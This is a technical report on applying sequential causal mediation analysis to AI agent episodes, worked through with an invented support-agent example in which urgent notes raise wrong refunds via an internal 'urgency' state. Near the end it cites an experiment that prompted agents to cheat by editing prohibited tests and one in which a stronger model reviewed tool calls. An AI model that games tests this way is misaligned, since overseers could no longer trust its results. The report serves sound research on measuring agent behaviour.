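# Sequential causal mediation analysis of multi-turn AI agent episodes

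## Agent episodes and the idea of a mediated effect

Causal mediation analysis is a group of statistical methods that divide the effect of one variable on another into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. Much of it was developed in epidemiology and the social sciences. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) introduces it with a trial in which researchers invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and gave 552 others a booklet of tips. They expected the workshops to reduce depressive symptoms, partly because more participants would find work. Mediation analysis is used to estimate how much of the benefit came from finding work and how much came from everything else about the workshops.

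The same question arises for AI agents, which are language models that work on a task in a loop, using tools or talking to people as they go. An experimenter can add a sentence to what the agent reads at the third step and see a different result forty steps later. The added sentence also changes the numbers computed inside the model, called activations, which the experimenter can record. Sequential causal mediation analysis, the version for interventions and mediators that recur over time, is used to determine how much of the change in the result came through those activations. Statisticians estimate this from randomised data. Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of neural networks, more often overwrite the activations directly, which is called activation patching.

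### One turn of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs, and other agents work similarly. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The software converts the prompt into a sequence of tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of one. The model uses these to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The result is either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out any tool request, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

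The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so the server can reuse computation it has already done. The transcript grows at its end until it becomes too long for the model to process easily, and then Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from a user's message to the agent's final reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls. From here on, a turn means a single cycle of input, model computation and action.

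Mediators are part of the model's computation. Current language models are mostly transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that at first represents little more than the token itself. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network processes the vector further. Each of these components adds its output to the vector without overwriting it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. After the last layer, the last token's vector determines the probabilities for the next token.

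Because each component adds its output to the stream, information already there can bypass the component, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. An input will therefore usually have other routes to the output besides any internal state a researcher picks out.

### What the experimenter records

One complete run of an agent on a task is an episode. Four symbols describe it, with t counting the turns:

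- A_t is the intervention, whatever the experimenter varies at turn t. It could be a message, a tool result, or a steering vector (a set of numbers added to the activations to push them in some direction). Statisticians call it the treatment.
- M_t is the internal state, or mediator: a recorded quantity computed from the model's activations at turn t, after A_t has come in.
- H_t is the history, everything on record from before the intervention at turn t. It can include material that the harness has since dropped from the prompt.
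- Y is the outcome, the score that the finished episode receives.

The score should normally depend on what happened in the world, which can differ from what the agent reported. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. It also sketches a test for a customer-support agent in which the grader looks up whether a refund went through.

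M_t needs more explanation because a transformer produces an enormous number of activations, none of them labelled. A common solution is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations with weights fitted to predict something of interest. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, built probes for an agent that navigates websites. Over 300 episodes the agent took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them referred to something absent from the page's list of possible actions. A probe on layer 18, applied before the model had produced any output for that step, distinguished these hallucinated actions from valid ones with an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a score, split at a threshold into "high" and "low", would serve as M_t.

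A probe can predict an outcome without picking out a cause of it. Aghzal and colleagues went further by pushing the activations along the probe's direction, which reduced hallucinations by as much as 85% but turned 7% of valid actions into hallucinated ones. This is decent evidence that the direction plays some causal part. Mediation analysis is needed to estimate how much of a particular input's effect runs through that direction.

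### Potential outcomes

We first consider a single turn and drop the subscript. Let A be 1 if the experimenter intervenes and 0 if not. Each episode has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the score it would receive with the intervention, and Y(0) is the score it would receive without it. The total effect is the average difference, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the mean over episodes. An ordinary run shows only one of the two scores, but if the experimenter assigns the intervention by coin flip, the average scores of the two groups estimate the two means.

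The mediator also has potential values. M(1) is the state this episode would show with the intervention, and M(0) is the state it would show without it. Y(a, m) is the score the episode would get if the experimenter set the intervention to a and the mediator to m.

Mediation analysis combines these into a nested quantity, Y(a, M(b)), which is the score under intervention a when the mediator takes the value it would have had under b. Y(1, M(1)) is just Y(1), but the quantity is strange when a and b differ. Y(1, M(0)), for example, is the score an episode would get with the intervention if its internal state were what it would have been without it. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, object that this joins two logically incompatible conditions, since no individual is ever both exposed and unexposed, and they doubt that health policy can make much use of the result.

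*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, so patients on it take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To find out how much aspirin a given patient would take without the drug, researchers have to withhold the drug from that patient, and they can rarely test the same people under both conditions. With a language model, they can run the same text with and without an added sentence and save the activations both times, which makes activation patching possible.

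The mean of the nested quantity gets its own symbol:

θ^{ab} = E[Y(a, M(b))]

The first superscript is the intervention, and the second is the condition that supplies the mediator. With two conditions there are four such means, and every effect in the one-turn analysis is a difference between two of them.

### A refund that should not have gone out

Suppose a company runs a support agent, and an experimenter studies only tickets on which a refund would be a mistake. For a random half of these tickets, the experimenter adds a note to the agent's input stressing that the matter is urgent (A = 1). A probe records whether an "urgency" state inside the model is high (M = 1) or low (M = 0). The outcome is Y = 1 if the agent issues the refund and Y = 0 if it does not. The example is invented, but an urgency state is a reasonable thing to look for, because *Emotion Concepts and their Function in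 a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Note (A) | Urgency state (M) | Probability of this state, given A | Mean of Y (share of wrong refunds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (low) | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 (high) | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 (low) | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 (high) | 0.8 | 0.60 |

The note raises the chance of a high-urgency state from 0.2 to 0.8. The exact text nearly determines a model's activations, so if the probe reads them before the agent starts writing, these probabilities reflect differences between tickets. Some complaints put the model in the high state without a note, and some leave it in the low state despite one.

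To get θ^{ab}, take the two refund rates from the rows with A = a and weight them by the probabilities from the rows with A = b. In symbols this is a formula that both Pearl and Steen and Vansteelandt derive:

θ^{ab} = Σ_m E[Y | A = a, M = m] × P(M = m | A = b)

The four results are

- θ^{11} = 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.52
- θ^{00} = 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14
- θ^{10} = 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.28
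- θ^{01} = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.26

The first two are the ordinary refund rates with and without the note. The other two can't be observed in any group of actual episodes, and their calculated values are correct only if M and Y have no hidden common cause. For example, a customer's anger might raise the urgency state and also make a refund more likely for reasons unrelated to that state. The table's rows would then mix the effect of the state with the effect of the anger.

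The total effect of the note is 0.52 − 0.14 = 0.38, or 38 extra wrong refunds per hundred tickets. If we keep the note but return each ticket's urgency state to what it would have been without the note, the wrong-refund rate drops from 0.52 to 0.28. This drop of 0.24 is the **total indirect effect**, θ^{11} − θ^{10}. The remaining 0.28 − 0.14 = 0.14 is the **pure direct effect**, θ^{10} − θ^{00}, the part of the note's effect that does not go through the recorded urgency state.

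We can also omit the note but give the urgency state the value that the note would have produced. The refund rate then rises from 0.14 to 0.26. This gain of 0.12 is the **pure indirect effect**, θ^{01} − θ^{00}. It is half the size of the total indirect effect, although both measure influence through the urgency state, because high urgency raises the refund rate less without a note. In the table, moving from low to high urgency adds 0.20 to the refund rate without a note (0.10 to 0.30) and 0.40 with one (0.20 to 0.60). The note raises the probability of high urgency by 0.6 in both cases, so the total indirect effect is 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24 and the pure indirect effect is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12.

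The difference between them is the **interaction term**:

θ^{11} − θ^{10} − θ^{01} + θ^{00} = 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12

The interaction is the part of the effect that occurs only when the note is in the prompt and the state it produced is also present. The total effect is the sum of the pure direct effect, the pure indirect effect and the interaction: 0.14 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.38.

A treatment's total effect can come entirely from its interaction with the mediator. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. Without the drug, the patient takes no aspirin. If aspirin is kept at that level, the drug does nothing, so the pure direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing for the disease, the pure indirect effect is zero too, yet the drug cures the patient.

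Whether the two routes interact also depends on the scale. In the table, the note doubles the refund rate and the high state triples it. Measured in ratios, the note's direct effect is a factor of 2 whichever way one computes it (0.28/0.14 = 0.52/0.26 = 2), the indirect effect is a factor of about 1.86 both times, and there is no interaction. Steen and Vansteelandt point out that the same definitions work for ratios as for differences, but a statement that the two routes "interact" means little unless the scale is given. All the effects below are differences unless marked otherwise.

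One sensible experiment is to hold the urgency state constant and measure the effect the note still has. This gives what Pearl calls a controlled direct effect. In this example there are two, 0.10 with the state held low and 0.30 with it held high. Subtracting each from the total effect leaves 0.28 or 0.08, and neither remainder measures the effect that passed through the state. Pearl defines the indirect effect through nested quantities because, although holding the mediator constant blocks the indirect route, no variable can be held constant to block the direct one.

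### Two things called the natural indirect effect

The ideas go back to *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992), which introduced the terms "pure" and "total". Robins and Greenland also warned that randomising the exposure alone does not separate direct from indirect effects. Pearl later restated the definitions using structural causal models and called the effects "natural", because the mediator takes whatever value it would naturally have had rather than one set by an experimenter.

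Authors have since used "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. Pearl withholds the treatment and changes the mediator to the value it would take under treatment, which gives the pure indirect effect, 0.12 in the refund example. Steen and Vansteelandt keep the treatment and change the mediator back to the value it would take without treatment, which gives the total indirect effect, 0.24. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do the same and explain the discrepancy in a footnote. Adding Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects gives 0.14 + 0.12 = 0.26, well short of the total effect of 0.38. Pearl's paper clearly states that the two need not add up to the total outside linear models, but this statement is easy to miss.

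| Name used here | Formula | Refund example | Also known as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | θ^{11} − θ^{00} | 0.38 | average causal effect |
| Pure direct effect | θ^{10} − θ^{00} | 0.14 | natural direct effect (Pearl; Steen and Vansteelandt) |
| Total direct effect | θ^{11} − θ^{01} | 0.26 | |
| Total indirect effect | θ^{11} − θ^{10} | 0.24 | natural indirect effect (Steen and Vansteelandt; Vaidyanathan and colleagues) |
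| Pure indirect effect | θ^{01} − θ^{00} | 0.12 | natural indirect effect (Pearl) |
| Interaction term | θ^{11} − θ^{10} − θ^{01} + θ^{00} | 0.12 | mediated interaction |

Pairing a pure effect with a total one splits the total effect into exactly two parts, either 0.14 + 0.24 or 0.26 + 0.12. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, observe that the choice is whether to count the interaction as part of the direct or the indirect effect, and that in many contexts it is somewhat arbitrary. From here on, this report always labels indirect effects "total" or "pure". It uses "natural direct effect" for both versions of the direct effect, in which the mediator stays at the value it would have had in one of the two conditions.

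### What changes with a second turn

Suppose the support episode continues after turn 1, in which the note raises the urgency state and the agent promises the customer that it will sort the matter out right away. Encouraged by this promise, the customer demands the money back today, and the demand becomes part of the history H_2. The experimenter tosses another coin for a second note, A_2, and the model computes a new urgency state, M_2, from a transcript that contains the first note, the agent's promise and the customer's demand.

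The first urgency state is thus a result of the first note and a cause of the second urgency state. It affects the second state through the words it led the agent to write and through activations from turn 1, which attention heads at turn 2 still draw on. The first note can also raise M_2 without acting through M_1, because it is still in the prompt. Its effect on the refund can therefore go through M_1 only, M_2 only, both, or neither. Daniel and colleagues count 24 ways to divide a total effect among four such routes so that the parts add up to the total, compared with two ways when there is only one mediator.

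Long episodes also make the cause of a failure harder to find. Aghzal and colleagues note that an agent may make a wrong decision and then execute a series of steps properly before anything undesirable happens, so a researcher who studies the step where the failure appears may miss its cause.

The customer's demand is a harder problem than the number of routes. The first note causes it, and it raises both the second urgency state and the chance of a refund, so statisticians call it an intermediate confounder. Díaz, Williams and Rudolph (2022), in *Efficient and flexible causal mediation with time-varying mediators, treatments, and confounders*, regard such variables as intrinsic to any study in which treatments and mediators recur over time, and an agent's transcript contains many of them. An analyst who ignores the demand will attribute refunds it caused to the second urgency state. Comparing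 only episodes with the same demand avoids that mistake, but it also removes any part of the first note's effect that came through the demand.

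## Choosing which effect to measure

The company in the refund example might want to know how urgent notes affect a whole conversation through the urgency state, or how a single note acts through the state at that turn. It might also want to know whether damping the state would reduce wrong refunds, or whether an old note that is still in the prompt affects the model a turn later. Statisticians have defined a different effect for each of these questions. The choice matters because, for the same agent, the share of a note's effect that passes "through the state" can be 100% under one definition and 0% under another.

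With two turns, Y(a_1, a_2, m_1, m_2) is the score an episode would get if the experimenter set the notes to a_1 and a_2 and the urgency states to m_1 and m_2. M_1(b_1) and M_2(b_1, b_2) are the urgency states the same episode would have had under notes b_1 and b_2. Everything else, such as the agent's promise and the customer's demand, follows from what the experimenter has set.

### Every note and every state

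The most literal extension of the one-turn analysis lets a and b stand for whole sequences of notes:

θ^{ab} = E[Y(a_1, a_2, M_1(b_1), M_2(b_1, b_2))]

Usually each sequence is either a note at every turn (1) or no notes at all (0). The total indirect effect is then

θ^{11} − θ^{10} = E[Y(1, 1, M_1(1), M_2(1, 1))] − E[Y(1, 1, M_1(0), M_2(0, 0))]

and the natural direct effect is the remainder, θ^{10} − θ^{00}. From the total indirect effect an investigator would learn how many wrong refunds would disappear if both notes stayed but the model had the urgency states of a conversation without notes.

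This mixture is strange because the formula takes M_2(0, 0) from a conversation in which no note ever pushed the agent to promise anything and puts it into a conversation with two notes, where the customer may already have demanded the money. In *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, Miles (2022) considers it extremely unlikely that data could determine natural indirect effects of treatments that vary over time.

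The direct effect has a different problem, described in a supplement to *Identification and estimation of mediational effects of longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Gilbert, Hoffman and colleagues, 2024). A longitudinal modified treatment policy is a rule that alters the treatment each person would otherwise have received, for instance by putting a patient on a ventilator one day later. The calculation sets both treatments and mediators. Gilbert and colleagues prove that the natural direct effect is zero if the last variable it sets on every causal path to the outcome is a mediator.

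The natural direct effect compares an episode with notes to the same episode without them, with the states held identical. Everything between the last state and the outcome therefore receives the same inputs in both cases, so the outcome is the same and the effect is zero.

Suppose M_t contains all of an agent's activations at one layer, for every token the model reads or writes during turn t. Later layers compute the reply from these activations alone. If a note can affect the world only through what the agent writes, the last variable set on every path from a note to the refund is a recorded state. The natural direct effect is then exactly zero, and the states "mediate" 100% of the effect. This holds whatever the notes say and whatever the states represent, so it shows only that the agent acts by computing.

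The states need not be complete at every turn. If the agent can issue refunds only at the last turn, a complete record of the last state is enough. Suppose the first note doesn't change M_1 but leads the agent to write something that angers the customer, which changes M_2. This whole route counts as indirect because it passes through M_2, the last state.

A single probe score is different, because the note's influence can also pass through the rest of the activations. The direct effect can then have any size, but that size depends on how much of the model the researcher chose to record. Comparing direct effects between two agents therefore makes little sense unless the recorded states are comparable.

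Interventions that respond to the agent are an exception, because the natural direct effect can then include routes that pass through a state. Suppose the harness adds a second note whenever the first reply sounds hesitant. The first note changes M_1, M_1 changes the reply, and the reply determines whether a second note arrives. In the natural direct effect, the second note takes the value it would have had after an unedited first turn, so the route A_1 → M_1 → A_2 → Y counts as direct. Gilbert and colleagues conjecture that the direct effect generally consists of the routes on which the last variable set is a treatment, and the indirect effect consists of those on which it is a mediator.

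### One note at a time

An episode with 40 turns has about a trillion possible sequences of notes, so no experiment can compare them all. In *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data*, Qian (2025) changes the intervention at only one turn and splits its effect into the part that passes through the state at that turn and the rest.

The method comes from micro-randomised trials, in which an app repeatedly randomises each participant. In the HeartSteps trial, the app randomised whether to send a suggestion to be active, five times a day for 42 days. The mediator was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, and the outcome was a measure of long-term activity.

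Let D be the behaviour policy, the rule by which the experimenter assigned notes in the recorded episodes. D_t^1 is the same rule except that turn t always gets a note, and D_t^0 is the same rule except that turn t never gets one. Qian calls these excursions from the policy. (Some turns may be ineligible, as when a HeartSteps participant is driving, and there both excursions leave the participant alone.) The central quantity is

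θ_t^{ab} = E[Y under D_t^a, with M_t set to its value under D_t^b]

For two turns this gives

θ_1^{ab} = E[Y(a, A_2, M_1(b), M_2)]

θ_2^{ab} = E[Y(A_1, a, M_1, M_2(A_1, b))]

where the behaviour policy supplies the note that the formula does not set. The total excursion effect of turn t splits in the same two ways as a one-turn effect:

θ_t^{11} − θ_t^{00} = (θ_t^{11} − θ_t^{10}) + (θ_t^{10} − θ_t^{00}) = (θ_t^{01} − θ_t^{00}) + (θ_t^{11} − θ_t^{01})

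The total indirect effect, θ_t^{11} − θ_t^{10}, is the part of one note's effect, in an otherwise ordinary episode, that would vanish if the model's state at that turn were as it would have been without the note. Because each turn has its own effect, an investigator can also see trends across turns. In HeartSteps, for example, the share of a suggestion's effect that went through the immediate step count grew as the trial went on.

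The direct effect of turn t includes every route from A_t to Y that does not go through M_t, even routes through later states. For example, the route A_1 → M_2 → Y belongs to the direct effect of turn 1, although it runs through the urgency state at turn 2. A small indirect excursion effect at turn 1 is therefore poor evidence that urgency is unimportant, since the note may act through urgency one turn later. An analyst can check for this by splitting the effect further into immediate and delayed parts.

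The formula for θ_1^{ab} is also ambiguous about M_2. Qian defines M_2 as the state the model would have had at turn 2 if nobody had edited M_1. Consider an agent in which the note always raises M_1, only M_1 raises M_2, and only M_2 triggers the refund. If we revert M_1 but hold M_2 at its unedited value, the refund still goes out and the total indirect effect is 0. If we instead let M_2 respond to the change in M_1, the refund stops and the effect is 1. Qian's formula for estimating the effect from data, however, averages over whatever happened after each value of M_t, which amounts to letting later states respond.

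The two versions agree if M_1 has no influence on later states that matter, which is unlikely because an agent's later prompts contain its own earlier words. From here on, θ_t^{ab} means the version in which later turns follow from the edited turn. It is the one-turn quantity with the rest of the episode included in Y.

### Why the other notes matter

The excursion effect of one note depends on how often the experimenter sends the others. In the refund example, suppose the chance of a wrong refund is a number from the first turn's table times a number from a similar table for the second turn, divided by 0.33. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore the customer's demand and let each turn's state depend only on that turn's note and on chance, so the averages multiply. Averaging the second table over its states, as before, gives θ^{11} = 0.42 with a second note and θ^{00} = 0.24 without one.

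If a fair coin decides whether an episode gets the second note, the second-turn average is (0.42 + 0.24)/2 = 0.33, and the first note's effect is 0.38 × 0.33/0.33 = 0.38, as before. If 90% of episodes get the second note, the average is 0.9 × 0.42 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.402, and the first note's effect is 0.38 × 0.402/0.33, or about 0.46.

| Episodes with a second note | Second-turn average | Total effect of the first note | Part lost if M_1 reverts (total indirect effect) |
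|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.402 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

The model, the note and the tickets are the same in every row. Two laboratories that used different coins would correctly report different effects.

Here the notes reinforce each other, but treatments can also weaken each other. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) gives an example in which app users tire of being prompted. Let β_t be the effect of a prompt at time t by itself, α_t the loss when prompts arrive at both t and t + 1, and p the probability of a prompt. The excursion effect is then β_t − (α_{t−1} + α_t)p, which falls as prompts become more common. In another example from the paper, a prompt makes the person less likely to be eligible for the next one, which reduces its own effect. An urgent note that makes the agent close the ticket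 immediately would lose part of its effect in the same way, because there would be no second turn to treat.

Qian regards the dependence as an advantage, since the effect describes what a prompt does under realistic conditions. This is convincing for an app that will keep sending prompts at about the trial's rate. It is less convincing for agents if the experimenter used a fair coin to decide when to show notes because it was statistically convenient, and no deployed agent will see notes on half its turns. In that case, the experimenter should report the probabilities along with the effect, or choose probabilities closer to those in deployment.

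The effects of single turns therefore need not add up to the effect of the whole sequence. In the example, sending both notes instead of neither raises the wrong-refund rate from 0.10 to 0.66, a difference of 0.56. With fair coins, the excursion effects of the two turns are 0.38 and 0.18, which sum to 0.56. With notes on 90% of turns, they are 0.463 and 0.263, which sum to 0.726. The effects always add up to the whole for two turns with independent fair coins, but generally don't with other probabilities or in longer episodes. Dividing the whole effect among turns so that the shares add up requires another method, such as Shapley values.

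### States drawn at random

Interventional effects use a state drawn at random from the other condition, whereas the effects described so far use the state that the same episode would have had in that condition. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen defined interventional effects for repeated treatments in 2017, and Díaz and colleagues extended the method to confounders that arise both before and after the mediator within a turn.

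Let G_1(b) and G_2(b) be a pair of states drawn together from episodes with note sequence b. For two turns,

E[Y(a_1, a_2, G_1(b), G_2(b))] = Σ E[Y(a_1, a_2, m_1, m_2)] × P(M_1(b) = m_1, M_2(b) = m_2)

where the sum runs over all pairs (m_1, m_2). The interventional indirect effect keeps both notes and changes the source of the draws from episodes with notes to episodes without. The direct effect removes the notes and draws from episodes without notes both times. An investigator would learn how the wrong-refund rate would change if some modification to the agent gave its urgency states the distribution they have in conversations without notes. This suits a company that intends to control the state and doesn't much mind which ticket gets which value.

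It also doesn't require knowing which state a particular episode would have had under other notes, so the analysis needs no cross-world assumptions and can handle intermediate confounders like the customer's demand, provided they are recorded.

Gilbert and colleagues used effects of this kind to study about 3,300 patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in New York in spring 2020, with acute kidney injury as the mediator. They estimated that if doctors had put patients on ventilators one day later, four-day survival would have risen by 5.9 percentage points (standard error 3.8). Less kidney injury accounted for a gain of 8.3 points (standard error 2.7), and all other routes for a loss of 2.4 (standard error 3.9). The loss could easily be due to chance, but the example shows why one might want to separate the routes. A note to an agent could likewise do harm through one state and good by other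 routes, which the total effect alone would not reveal.

However, the two parts need not add up to the ordinary total effect. If we replace the states of an episode with notes with random ones from other episodes with notes, the outcome can change, because the new states may not fit the ticket. The two parts add up instead to E[Y(1, 1, G_1(1), G_2(1))] − E[Y(0, 0, G_1(0), G_2(0))], a total in which every state is a random draw.

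Miles has a more serious objection, which is that the indirect effect can be nonzero although the mediator carries no effect in any individual. A one-turn version of the refund experiment shows how:

- The note causes half the tickets to go to a supervisor, who refuses every refund. The handover also raises the agent's urgency state.
- On the other half, the state stays low with or without the note.
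- Without a note, there are no handovers and every state is low.
- The agent would issue a wrong refund only with the note in its prompt, a high state and no supervisor.

That combination never occurs, so there are no wrong refunds and the note's total effect is zero. If the urgency states are instead drawn at random from the episodes with notes, half are high, and the agent still has half the tickets, so a quarter of all tickets end in a wrong refund. Draws from the episodes without notes produce no wrong refunds. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 0.25, even though the urgency state transmitted no effect on any ticket. Miles proves that this false effect can come arbitrarily close to 0.25 or −0.25.

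VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated such cases and thought them extremely unusual, because they require the note to change the state only on tickets where the state does not change the outcome. Miles replies that an assumption ruling this out still does not guarantee the right sign when all the individual effects are in the same direction. The problem seems more likely to arise with agents than with most medical treatments, because a note can easily change which tool or person determines the outcome.

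The zero-direct-effect result can also apply to interventional effects, although Gilbert and colleagues say it need not. If the experimenter fixes the notes in advance and the recorded states determine the outcome, then changing the notes while drawing the same states does not change the outcome, so the interventional direct effect is also zero.

A variant by Zheng and van der Laan, also from 2017, draws each state from its distribution given everything that has happened in the episode so far. The second urgency state would then be drawn from the states the model has without notes when the transcript contains the customer's demand. If the first note caused the demand, the demand still raises the drawn state, so the path from note to demand to second state to refund moves from the indirect effect to the direct one. The states now fit their episodes, and if there are no hidden common causes,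 drawing them this way from the episode's own condition reproduces ordinary episodes, so the parts do add up to the ordinary total.

Díaz and colleagues define a direct effect as the effect along all routes that avoid the mediator at every turn, and they object that the resulting direct effect does not meet this definition. Miles also shows, for a single turn, that conditioning the draw on the intermediate confounder does not remove the false indirect effects.

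### Chosen routes

Path-specific effects let the investigator choose which causal routes to measure. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (Ou, He and Nabi, 2026) defines them for any number of treatments and intermediate variables. The treatment takes its active value along the chosen routes and its reference value along all others. A route cannot pass through a later treatment.

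Suppose only the first note varies, and we want to know whether it still acts on the model at turn 2 because it is in the prompt. The route is A_1 → M_2 → Y, bypassing M_1. Write M_2(a, m_1) for the second state when the first note is a and the first state is m_1. In a formula that Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, give for this structure, the effect is

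E[Y(0, M_1(0), M_2(1, M_1(0)))] − E[Y(0, M_1(0), M_2(0, M_1(0)))]

where the first argument of Y is the first note. Only the second state "sees" the note. An investigator would learn how much the old note does through the second state without help from the first. If the answer is a lot, deleting the note from the transcript after turn 1 could prevent some wrong refunds.

T states give 2^T routes from the first note alone, so an investigator with a long episode has to choose a few to measure. Data also cannot separate some routes from others. Suppose we want to measure everything the first note does through M_2, but the note changes the customer's demand, which affects both M_2 and, by other means, the refund. The demand would need its value with the note when it affects M_2, and its value without the note when it affects the refund by other means. A variable that would need two values at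 once in this way is called a recanting witness.

Steen and Vansteelandt describe a 2005 result by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl: in a structural model with independent errors and no hidden variables, data determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. Repeated interventions make this condition harder to meet. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, points out that a recanting witness for just one treatment prevents the data from determining the effect of the whole sequence.

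One option is to define direct and indirect effects differently. Mittinty and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models*, study one treatment followed by many mediator measurements, and count a route as indirect only if its first step from the treatment is to a mediator. In the refund episode, a route from the note to M_1 to the promise to the demand to the refund is indirect. If the note provokes the demand through activations other than the urgency state, and the demand then raises M_2, the route is direct. They consider this definition more logical because what the demand sets off should be attributed to the demand, and they say that counting every route through a mediator as indirect would require overly strict assumptions.

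*Mediation analysis of time‐to‐event endpoints accounting for repeatedly measured mediators* (Vansteelandt, Linder and colleagues, 2019) applied a path-specific effect to LEADER, a cardiovascular trial in which some patients died before doctors could measure the mediator. Agent episodes that end early are also missing mediator measurements.

The effect along the chosen routes and the effect along all the others add up to the ordinary total because both use the same intermediate mean. Ou and colleagues illustrate this with data from 2,850 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, estimating how sustained smoking affects blood pressure through body mass index, measured at four examinations. With flexible machine-learning models, they estimated an effect of −0.65 mm Hg through body mass index (95% interval −1.19 to −0.12) and +0.78 through everything else (−0.14 to 1.70), for a total of 0.13.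 With simple regressions, the estimates were −1.82 and −2.83, for a total of −4.65. Each pair adds up to its total, but this doesn't show that either pair is correct. The analysis also included only people who survived and stayed in the study until the last examination.

### Matching the effect to the question

Excursion effects are the most practical starting point for long agent episodes, because the number of quantities to estimate grows with the number of turns rather than the number of sequences. But they are narrow, so an investigator who wants to know what controlling the state would achieve, or whether an old note still has an effect, needs one of the other effects in the table. Estimating any of these effects requires that the notes, states and outcome share no hidden common causes. Randomising the notes rules out hidden causes that affect the notes, but not those shared by the states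 and the outcome.

| Question | Effect | Further assumptions | Do the parts sum to the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the effect of all the notes goes through all the states? | Whole-sequence natural effects | Cross-world independence; no intermediate confounders | Yes, but the direct part is zero if the states carry everything |
| How much of one note's effect goes through the state at that turn? | Natural excursion effects (Qian) | Cross-world independence at that turn; the note changes nothing before M_t that affects both M_t and the outcome; a behaviour policy worth asking about | Yes, for that turn; effects of different turns need not sum to the whole |
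| What would happen if the states had the distribution they have without notes? | Interventional effects (Díaz and colleagues) | Every state under comparison can occur at the relevant histories; all intermediate confounders on record | Not to the ordinary total in general |
| What if each state instead followed its no-note distribution given the episode so far? | Zheng and van der Laan's variant | The same | Yes, if there are no hidden common causes |
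| How much travels along one named route? | Path-specific effects (Ou and colleagues) | Cross-world independence; no recanting witness | Yes, together with all the other routes |

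## Designing a randomised experiment over turns

An excursion effect describes a departure from the behaviour policy, so the experimenter has to specify that policy and program the harness to follow it. A suitable design is the micro-randomised trial, used in mobile-health studies such as HeartSteps. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language-model agents. At each eligible point in an episode, the study randomised whether a stronger model would review the agent's next tool call or, in another experiment, whether the agent would get a note encouraging it to cheat. It treated the agents as black boxes and recorded no activations. A mediation experiment needs the same randomisation plus a recorded state at every turn, and the method for the second part still comes from mobile health.

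### What to vary

| What varies | Suitable control | What a difference in outcomes shows |
|---|---|---|
| A message, such as the urgent note | A neutral note of similar length | The urgent wording affects the outcome by some route |
| A tool result | The unaltered result | What the agent reads about the world affects the outcome |
| An edit to the context, such as deleting an old note | The unedited context | The old text still has an influence at this turn |
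| A steering vector | A random vector of the same size | This direction in the activations affects the outcome, whether or not ordinary inputs move the model along it |

The control should be chosen as carefully as the intervention. If half the tickets get an urgent note and the other half get nothing, the experiment can't separate the effect of urgency from the effect of having any note. Sawarni and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems in which some tests contradict each other. After a failed submission, the agent got either a note encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited, or a neutral note. *Knocked Off Course* (2026), a study of models that control moving robots, compared each edit to a model's activations with twenty edits of the same size in random directions.

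An altered tool result can contradict the rest of the environment. If the agent reads that a parcel has arrived and then looks up the order again, it may find that the parcel is still in transit. The measured effect then includes the agent's reaction to the contradiction.

If the experimenter uses a steering vector to push the activations along an "urgency" direction and records the position along that direction at the same place, the intervention has set the mediator directly. The mediator should instead be a state further downstream. Even there, a probe may give wrong readings. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) warns that probes trained on unsteered activations may no longer match their target traits once an earlier vector has shifted the activations.

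A_t should record what the coin flip assigned, even if delivery went wrong. When the model that wrote the cheating notes failed to produce one, Sawarni and colleagues used a scripted note and kept the original assignment. Dropping these turns would be risky because the failures may be more common on some kinds of task.

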